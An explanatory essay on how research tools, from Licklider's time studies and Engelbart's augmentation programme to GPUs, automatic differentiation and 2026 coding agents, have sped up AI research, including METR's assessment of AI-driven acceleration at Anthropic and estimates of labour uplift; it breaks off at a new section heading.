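Better tools can speed up research even if the researchers stay the same. A tool may save time on one step, as a calculator does. It may also make a new kind of experiment possible or let people build on one another's work, as shared units let one laboratory use another's measurements. Researchers' tools improved enormously over AI's first 60 years, so poor tools might explain why progress was slow for so long and then sped up.

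### Licklider's working day

In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He had found no such study of a scientist's or engineer's mental work, so he studied himself. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and saw the answer as soon as they were finished. Once, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise. No two had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to compare them.

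If a machine had done all the preparation instantly, then by Amdahl's law Licklider would have worked at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as fast. With a machine that made the preparation five times faster, the gain would have been:

1 / (0.15 + 0.85/5) = 1 / 0.32 ≈ 3.1

Faster computers alone would have saved researchers little time, because most of the delay came before the computer started work. Licklider imagines someone who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and gets an answer next week, after the computer has taken 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. A computer ten times as fast would save about five minutes of that week. Licklider wanted people to work with the computer directly, and to share each machine among many users so that they could afford it.

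The 85% figure comes from one person, Licklider, who admitted that the sample was inadequate. He hoped he was not typical but feared he was. The division between preparing and thinking may also be too neat, since someone who plots a graph by hand might have an idea while doing it.

But the calculation leaves out a benefit that might be larger. Licklider was embarrassed to notice that he chose what to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. The factor of 6.7 applies only to the work he was already doing. With better tools he could also have attempted problems he had been avoiding, and Amdahl's law doesn't measure the value of that work.

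Researchers can save the time they spend on preparation only once. Computers now calculate and plot so quickly that making them another thousand times faster at these tasks would barely help someone with Licklider's job. Tools can keep speeding up research only if they keep removing new obstacles, and one way to do that is to use each tool to build the next.

### Engelbart's programme

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, argued that intelligence was unlikely to be what limited people's intellectual effectiveness. People solve complex problems by breaking them into small steps, and they rely on physical tools, language, methods and training. Engelbart thought researchers should redesign all of these together.

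The plan was to pursue the quickest gains first and use the extra effectiveness to get the next ones. Engelbart expected the quickest gains to come from giving each person a computer with a screen and developing new ways of working with it. Programmers would be the first users, partly because it is easy to check whether a program works. The laboratory would also have to write many programs, so anything that helped programmers would speed up its own research. Engelbart called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan.

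Some of the report's claims were very optimistic. In a fictional demonstration, three people working together on the system are perhaps ten times as effective as three people without it. Engelbart made up that figure to illustrate the possibilities, and the proposed research was meant to measure the actual gains.

In 1968 Engelbart showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the tools his group had built, including linked text, email, video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

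### Why the group did not pull ahead

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this case on a blog in November 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. Engelbart had no such ambition, but Hanson thought he had come closer to the plan than anyone else. Engelbart knew what computer tools would look like long before most people did, and he led a skilled team for years. Yet the tools didn't seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving them.

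Hanson's explanation is that a good tool needs not only a few key insights but also thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use such tools. He doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had misjudged which part of intellectual work is hard. Cutting and pasting text is easier than retyping it, but the hard part of writing is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which people do by mental processes they can't observe. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into dealing with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% would turn out to be 2%.

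Yudkowsky also pointed out that a small group gets nearly all its technology from other people. If it creates 1% of the progress it uses, making its own staff 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. Engelbart's group could improve its own software but still had to wait for outside companies to make better chips.

Yudkowsky illustrates the limits of such a loop with a compiler, a program that turns code into a form the computer can run. Suppose it can make any program 20% faster, and somebody runs it on itself. The faster compiler finds a little more to improve, so the gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never exceeds 25%. If g is the first gain and each gain leads to another k times as large, the total is:

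g + kg + k²g + … = g / (1 − k), when k is less than 1

Here g is 20% and k is 0.2. If k were 1 or more, the gains would continue without limit, like a nuclear chain reaction. According to Yudkowsky, Engelbart's k was far below 1 because his tools improved only a small part of the work of making better tools.

Hanson objected that office workers with modern computers are surely much more than 10% more productive than those of the 1950s, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that a large increase in productivity matters here only if people can use it to produce further increases. Hanson also asked why only a change to the mind should count as improving the means of improvement, since many earlier innovations had let people change things they couldn't change before.

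Under both explanations, a small group can't easily advance faster than a world full of other inventors. Yudkowsky thought a tool that was itself a mind could change this by taking over the work that outsiders do. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds should succeed where UberTool would not.

Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, suggests that a tool needs more than the ability to change itself to keep improving. It used rules of thumb to solve problems and could modify those rules, including the rules for making new ones. It won a championship in a war game, but its improvements to itself soon stopped leading to more. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the kind of abstract insight that people have. Lenat's own explanation, which Hanson found plausible, led Lenat to start a different project, Cyc.

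Licklider's record suggests that the hidden part of thinking explains why gains stop better than it explains why they were small. If clerical work really took 85% of a researcher's time, removing it would yield a gain of much more than 2%, but no more than 6.7-fold. Engelbart's case is inconclusive because his group also ran out of money. The wider history fits Hanson's account fairly well, since the mouse and linked text spread around the world and many people improved them over several decades.

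### Graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) became one of the most important tools for AI research, although engineers developed them to draw images for video games. The chips do many simple calculations at once, as neural networks require. At first, using them for anything other than graphics meant rewriting the problem as a set of drawing operations. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its GPUs in a language similar to C.

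Three years later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used a graphics processor to find out whether networks with many layers were a bad idea or just needed more training. These networks had not seemed to work better than shallow ones, but training them for long enough to tell might take weeks or months on an ordinary processor.

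Cireşan and colleagues trained five large networks with plain backpropagation, the standard training method since the 1980s. A graphics card made the main calculations about 40 times faster. The best network trained in 114.5 hours, which would have taken about six months on an ordinary processor. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the best published method, which was more complicated. Training all five networks took 15 days instead of about 20 months, so the group could compare several designs in less time than an ordinary processor would have needed to train one.

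The card was only part of the reason for the result. Cireşan and colleagues also stretched and rotated the training images at random, so the network rarely trained on the same picture twice. A difference of four digits is also small. The more important result was that a method many people had given up on could match much more elaborate ones.

Graphics processors also made larger networks easier to train. In 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. As Hooker (2020) recounts in *The Hardware Lottery*, another group did the same task a year later with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors. This brought the experiment within a university laboratory's budget.

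### Software that works out the derivatives

Each step of training needs a derivative for every parameter, which measures how much a small change to that parameter would change the error. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes how people who invented a new kind of model often had to derive the formulas by hand and then program them, which was slow and easy to get wrong. They could instead estimate the derivatives by changing one parameter at a time and measuring the error, but a network with 12 million parameters would then need about 12 million extra runs for each training step.

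Automatic differentiation avoids both problems. The software records every elementary operation in a calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. It then works backwards from the error and uses the chain rule of calculus to find how much each earlier number contributed. This gives the derivatives for all the parameters at once, usually with two or three times as much computation as the original calculation, and always with less than six times as much.

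Researchers could already train standard networks efficiently with backpropagation, which is a special case of automatic differentiation. With the general method, they could also train almost any program they could write, including one with loops and branches, without first deriving gradients by hand. This saved time and made it practical to try designs that would have been too laborious before.

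PyTorch, a free software library that began at Facebook, combines automatic differentiation with graphics processors. In older systems such as Theano, the user had to describe the whole network in a mini-language before running any of it, which made mistakes hard to find. PyTorch carries out each operation immediately (*Symbolic Techniques for Deep Learning*, 2020), so a researcher can write a network as an ordinary Python program, stop it halfway and inspect the intermediate values.

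People who use the same library can also take someone else's network, change one part and run it again. The library itself was a shared effort. *PyTorch* (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) lists authors from Facebook, Google, Nvidia, Twitter, two universities and several smaller companies. This collaboration is closer to Hanson's large community of tool builders than to a company that keeps its tools to itself.

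### Shared datasets

A shared dataset lets researchers compare methods without repeating each other's experiments. The digits that Cireşan and colleagues used come from MNIST, which has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Other groups had been publishing their error rates on MNIST for more than a decade, so Cireşan and colleagues only had to report their own error rate to show that the simple network had beaten them all.

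ImageNet did the same for photographs on a much larger scale. It appeared in 2009, and from 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Before ImageNet, a researcher with a large network had few labelled photographs to train it on and no widely accepted way to show that it was better. In 2012 a deep network trained on two graphics cards had an error rate of about 15% in the contest, compared with 26% for the next-best entry. Sceptics could not easily dismiss the result, because every team had faced the same test. Baydin and colleagues note that deep learning has dominated computer vision since then.

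### The hardware lottery

An idea may look bad if the tools it needs don't exist yet. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the important methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poorly suited to them, and the methods did not clearly succeed until about 20 years later. Many AI researchers in the 1980s also used the languages LISP and Prolog, which are good for manipulating symbols and logical rules but awkward for the large numerical calculations that neural networks need.

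The available hardware may still be influencing which research ideas succeed. Computer Architecture Today, a blog by computer architects, points out that current AI chips concentrate on multiplying large grids of numbers, which is what today's commercial networks mostly do. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that this speeds up the favoured designs while holding back others. Most language models use a design called the transformer, and chips that suit it could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which produces text by a different method. If general-purpose AI needs an idea that current systems lack, specialised chips might make that idea expensive to test.

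*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues, however, that researchers can also influence what hardware companies build, for example by writing software for a new type of chip before it is widely available. Graphics processors happened to suit neural networks, but companies built the AI chips that followed because neural networks had already succeeded.

Hooker admits that it is hard to know what would have happened with different hardware. Neural networks did badly on the wrong machines and well on the right ones, but we don't know whether some other approach would have done even better on machines that nobody built. The part of the claim about delay therefore has much better support than the part about the wrong ideas winning.

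### Late tools or limited minds?

The late arrival of research tools explains the timing of AI progress better than the limits of the unaided mind do. The tools changed shortly before progress sped up, and human minds did not change. The digit experiment is especially good evidence because the researchers got a new result from an old training method mainly by running it on a faster machine.

But graphics processors alone can explain only a few years of the delay. According to Cireşan and colleagues, the computing power that one euro could buy had been growing 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. At that rate, a 40-fold speed-up equals five to eight years of progress. It may have saved more time in practice, because individual processor cores were improving more slowly than that.

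Better software wouldn't have been enough for researchers in 1990 either. The same money bought them at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power it would buy in 2010, so the six months of training on an ordinary processor would have taken them about 5,000 years. For most of the slow decades, then, the tool AI researchers lacked was a sufficiently powerful computer, and they could do little to get one sooner.

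The late arrival of tools explains less in the case of automatic differentiation, which existed long before it was widely used in machine learning. Bert Speelpenning had a working automatic version in 1980, and a system for neural networks included one by 1988. Yet *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) still described it as "underused, if not unknown" in machine learning. Baydin and colleagues found that the machine learning and automatic differentiation communities had largely been unaware of each other and had sometimes rediscovered each other's results.

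That looks more like the human limit of narrow specialisation than a missing tool. It probably delayed AI much less than slow computers did, because backpropagation was already available for ordinary networks.

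## AI systems as research tools

Engelbart's tools made it easier to edit and link text, but people still had to do the thinking. AI systems can now write code, run experiments and sometimes suggest what to try next, so they can do parts of research that earlier tools couldn't. This might be one reason AI progress has sped up.

How much AI speeds up research depends on what we measure. An AI company can track how much code its engineers produce, how fast its models improve, or labour uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply the work its researchers get done. At Anthropic in autumn 2026, code per engineer had grown more than 45-fold since 2024, but its models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Labour uplift was probably somewhere in between.

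### METR's trials with software developers

METR ran one of the first careful tests of whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. From February to June 2025, 16 open-source developers chose tasks from projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown might have been tiny, but a speed-up was unlikely.

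Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. Perhaps they noticed how quickly it produced code but not how long they spent writing instructions and fixing mistakes. Whatever the reason, people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, which is a problem for any estimate based on self-reports.

The 19% figure describes the tools of early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. METR started a second trial that August with 57 developers, including ten from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

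| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Developers who returned for the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. But both of the newer intervals are consistent with no effect, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence for the size of any improvement.

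The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight take nine hours each and two take one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer submits only the eight slower tasks, the measured total falls from 80 hours to 72, a saving of 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves these developers. It also had trouble measuring time, because some developers worked on something else while they waited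 for an AI agent to finish.

Even perfectly measured time savings could overstate how much AI helps. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI affected both the speed and the value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in a few minutes that would otherwise have taken a day, but the chart may be worth less than a day's work, since the researcher might not have bothered to make it without AI. Respondents thought AI made them about three times as fast at the work they did, but made that work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

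### How much of the work AI does

AI companies now use AI far more heavily than the developers in the first trial did. Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026, according to the company's October securities filing, reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The share was over 80% in May, and in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

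Code output has also grown. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the filing, the figure for the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If both figures measure the same thing, code output grew more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, and it is unlikely that research output grew as much.

Anthropic itself says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't bring the next model forward by four years,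 because nobody would have spent that long on them.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the labour uplift implied by an eightfold increase in code. Kwa (2026) assumes that the code is no worse or more verbose than before, and concludes that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done.

Suppose a researcher used to spend half the week coding and half on other work. If every project needed fixed amounts of both, then even if coding took no time, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects, and so write at most twice as much code. Since code output rose eightfold, researchers must have substituted extra code for some of the other work. In a simple model where research output is the square root of the product of code and other work, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

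Others at METR disagree with Kwa's argument. One objection is that programmers may use the extra code to try more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before. AI may also write longer code for the same job. Even so, the calculation illustrates that an eightfold increase in code could come with a much smaller increase in research.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be poor at judging who did the important part.

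In an experiment from April, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of it in a total of 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

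In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions, and partly because people answer such questions badly.

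### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had a small team at the company, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

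METR's main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The measurement included models that Anthropic never released, which METR dated by when most employees could use them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The public models alone could be consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule this out. However, METR worked only from records and interviews and didn't ask to test the unreleased models itself.

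The result depends heavily on the analysis. With other reasonable choices, METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. It offers two possible explanations for this gap. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models. In that case, the company's recent progress would look faster than it was, and 1.9 would be too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would suggest that 1.4 is misleading about Anthropic.

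METR also lists reasons why the true acceleration could be different. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025, in which case part of the change is a return to normal. The company's models now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. The index covers only well-specified tasks, and more open-ended work may not have sped up as much.

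Only part of the acceleration comes from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a part in late 2025. If we take the 1.9 literally, 80% of the extra 0.9 means that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described signs that it soon might.

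*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding matters most for understanding what limits AI progress, but it is among the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the details of METR's evidence on bottlenecks, along with its estimates of algorithmic progress and its forecasts. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster.

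That reason is plausible, since a list of the bottlenecks at a leading company would be very useful to its competitors. But outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. METR also depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that criticising their redactions could affect how much they show it in future. It disclosed that one team member received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic during this period.

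There is still some reason to trust the conclusion, because wishful thinking is less likely to produce a result that people did not expect. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who helped devise the comparison of slow and automated companies, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Anthropic's estimate was also close. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that an unpublished version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

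This small difference matters because a doubling attributable to AI is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### Why doubled progress implies a larger labour uplift

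If AI made Anthropic's models improve twice as fast, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates roughly how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its redacted parts.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Researchers can improve the algorithms, but training compute grows only as fast as the company can get chips. Suppose that, before AI helped much, training compute grew fourfold a year and better algorithms contributed another factor of four, so effective compute grew 16-fold a year. To progress twice as fast, the company needs two years' growth in one, which is 16 × 16, or 256-fold. Training compute still provides only a factor of four, so algorithms have to provide a factor of 64.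 Since 64 is 4 × 4 × 4, the company needs three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year.

The multiple would be smaller if algorithms had contributed more to progress than training compute. If algorithms had contributed a factor of 16 a year and training compute a factor of four, it would be 2.5. Cotra estimates a multiple of 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain and AI may not have caused all of the speed-up.

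The next step is from algorithms to labour. Researchers have to test their ideas, and this takes experiment compute as well as work. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important and uses a standard economic formula called a Cobb-Douglas function:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, the speedup in algorithmic progress is the square root of the labour uplift. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore requires four to nine times the labour.

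The table applies these two steps to METR's range of estimates. It assumes that training compute and algorithms previously contributed equally, and that AI caused the whole speed-up.

| Speed of overall progress | Speed of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's models) | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
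| 3 | 5 | 25 |

Squaring turns a moderate uncertainty about progress into a very large one about labour. If the estimate for all developers is correct, researchers are getting about three times as much done, less than Anthropic's staff reported in March. If AI caused only 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, the uplift falls from 7.8 to about 6.

Improvements to algorithms tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Companies used to make up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips, which kept progress roughly steady. When AI speeds up research, the easy improvements run out sooner, but companies can't hire any faster than before. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

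Suppose, using made-up growth rates, that labour and experiment compute both had to double each year to keep algorithmic progress at its old speed. At 2.5 times that speed, a year of research needs 2.5 years' worth of this growth, so both would have to grow about 5.7-fold each year. If experiment compute still only doubles, labour has to grow 16-fold to compensate. Hiring provides a doubling, so AI has to provide a further factor of eight each year. An uplift that began at 6.25, the square of 2.5, would have to pass ten in about three months.

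After several months of faster progress, Cotra estimates that researchers at Anthropic now need an uplift of about ten. This is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passes. It is more than each would gain by becoming a team of ten, since a team of ten gets less than ten times as much done. In Yudkowsky's terms, AI would have given Anthropic faster thought, not just more thinkers, and Cotra doubts that the company could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people.

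Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models. Cotra finds the agreement with the calculation surprisingly good. But it is weak support, because the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI helped them, and the calculation could have produced almost any number from three to 25.

The square root is also an assumption. If labour matters more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast requires an uplift of only 3.7. With an exponent of 0.3, it requires 21. If extra labour can't make up for a lack of experiments at all, no uplift would be enough, so something else must have caused the acceleration. Whether labour can replace computing power therefore affects both the interpretation of METR's result and predictions of what happens next.

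### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

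The 88% and Anthropic's figure of over 90% could both come from the same way of working, because the companies are counting different things. Suppose an engineer describes a change, Claude writes all the code, and the engineer asks for one correction before accepting it. Anthropic would count this as code that Claude wrote, while Google DeepMind would probably count it as a change that needed a person.

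It might be better to compare the 12% of code changes at Google DeepMind that needed no such help with the 26% of research and development at Anthropic that Claude led. These figures also measure different things, since the first covers only code while the second includes research, and Claude could lead work that a person still helped with. But they suggest that the two companies differ in degree rather than being in opposite situations.

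In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The article also links it to a faster release schedule.

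This might or might not reflect a real change since October. The October report measured the speed of progress, while Kavukcuoglu gave a judgement about its cause, and AI could be a major factor in progress that continues at its old pace. If research is getting harder, Google DeepMind might need a great deal of help from AI to keep its index rising in a straight line. A company can also release models more often without improving them any faster.

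OpenAI's evidence falls somewhere between the other two. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes researchers who write code faster and run more experiments, often with several agents at once. The company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI thinks agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but warns that overall progress probably won't speed up as much as coding and experiments have, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

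An OpenAI update from November shows how uneven AI agents' abilities are. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run trained models. A company that gave agents all of this work would still have to wait for people to do what the agents can't.

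Using AI for research can also be expensive. Some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. At that rate, a year's use would cost over $8 million per person. The agents also use chips that are needed for experiments to test their suggestions.

### Scientists who have more ideas than they can test

A survey of scientists in other fields suggests what happens when AI speeds up only some stages of research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week.

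Seven hours is about 18% of a 40-hour week. If the scientists used the time they saved as productively as the rest, they would get about 1.2 times as much done. This gain is modest compared with the estimates for AI companies, though these scientists were also reporting their own impressions.

In the same survey, about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. AI helps people read papers, analyse data and come up with ideas, but it can't make cells grow faster. Hall likewise emphasises in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has helped less in the laboratory. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when early stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

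A growing backlog of untested ideas can be useful. A scientist with 100 ideas can test the best ten, and may learn more than if they had only ten ideas to begin with. How much this helps depends on how well people, or AI, can tell which ideas are promising before testing them.

AI research is different because its experiments run on computers. An agent can write an experiment, start it and read the results without anyone entering a laboratory, so AI can speed up testing as well as thinking. Anthropic regularly tests this by having its models make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. When a program has this much waste to remove, making it faster lets researchers run more experiments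 on the same chips.

But AI companies can still run out of chips, and they expect to run short of human attention. Like Embiricos at OpenAI, Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck, and it has Claude review code too. Anthropic ran an automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website, leaving the rest for people to find.

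### Why the laboratories' findings may differ

Anthropic may have gained more from AI than Google DeepMind has. It may have better coding models for internal use, or its researchers may rely on them more heavily. A gap of a few months in adoption could produce a large difference, since Claude went from leading under 1% of Anthropic's research and development to leading 26% of it in six months. If so, Google DeepMind's report describes roughly where Anthropic was earlier in 2026, and Google DeepMind's progress should soon speed up.

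Part of the difference could also come from the measurements. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period that may have been unusually slow, while Google DeepMind might have started from a faster one. The two companies also use different internal indexes, and we can't compare their units. METR's lower estimate for models from all developers fits this explanation fairly well, but it would also fit if Anthropic sped up a lot and most of its competitors did not.

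The companies may also explain similar events differently. When Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, Google DeepMind credited computing power and organisation. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic, but had to rely on judgement to divide the credit between AI and other factors. If a company reorganises its teams around AI agents and then makes faster progress, it is not obvious whether the agents or the reorganisation caused the speedup.

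Incentives could bias the reports in either direction. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down. Reporting rapid acceleration would help persuade both investors and governments. But reporting a factor of two would cross the company's own warning threshold, which gave it a reason to report slightly less, as it did in August. Google DeepMind, which assessed itself, might prefer to reassure people that humans are still in charge. METR had less stake in the answer than either company, which is a good reason to give its assessment more weight, even though most of the evidence is hidden.

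Independent tests support some of Google DeepMind's caution. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found that agents trying to invent a new training method achieved at most 15% of the gain from a method that people had invented. But AI doesn't have to invent whole methods to speed up research. If it does most of the programming and runs most of the experiments, people can spend more time on the parts it does badly. The pace of progress could then double even if AI remains bad at inventing methods, provided researchers have enough computing power to test the additional ideas.

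## Experiments and computing power

More ideas speed up progress only if someone can test which ones work. In AI research, testing usually means training models, which takes chips. If AI agents increase the work on new ideas tenfold while the number of chips stays the same, progress might speed up a great deal or hardly at all.

### Why researchers have to run their ideas

Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will hold before they build it. Nobody has a theory of neural networks good enough to do the same, so researchers have to train networks to find out whether a change helps.

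Testing each change on its own isn't enough to predict their combined effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute several well-known improvements to language models saved one at a time. Multiplied together, the savings came to a factor of 21.7, but when the group put all the improvements into one model, it saved only a factor of 7.9.

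A test can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong settings. With the right settings, a simple training method called stochastic gradient descent works almost as well for transformers as another method, Adam, though people long thought it was inherently worse. A fair test of one idea can therefore take many training runs.

Companies save compute by testing on small models. With enough chips for ten full-size runs, a company could instead do 1,000 runs that each use a hundredth of the compute. But the results sometimes don't carry over to large models. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues used fairly small models to work out how to divide a growing amount of training compute between larger networks and more text, and recommended putting most of it into larger networks. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the network and the text should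 grow in equal proportion. Other researchers later traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the original study. Over the range that Kaplan's group had tested, the two approaches work about equally well, and the difference only becomes large in bigger training runs.

### How much compute past ideas needed

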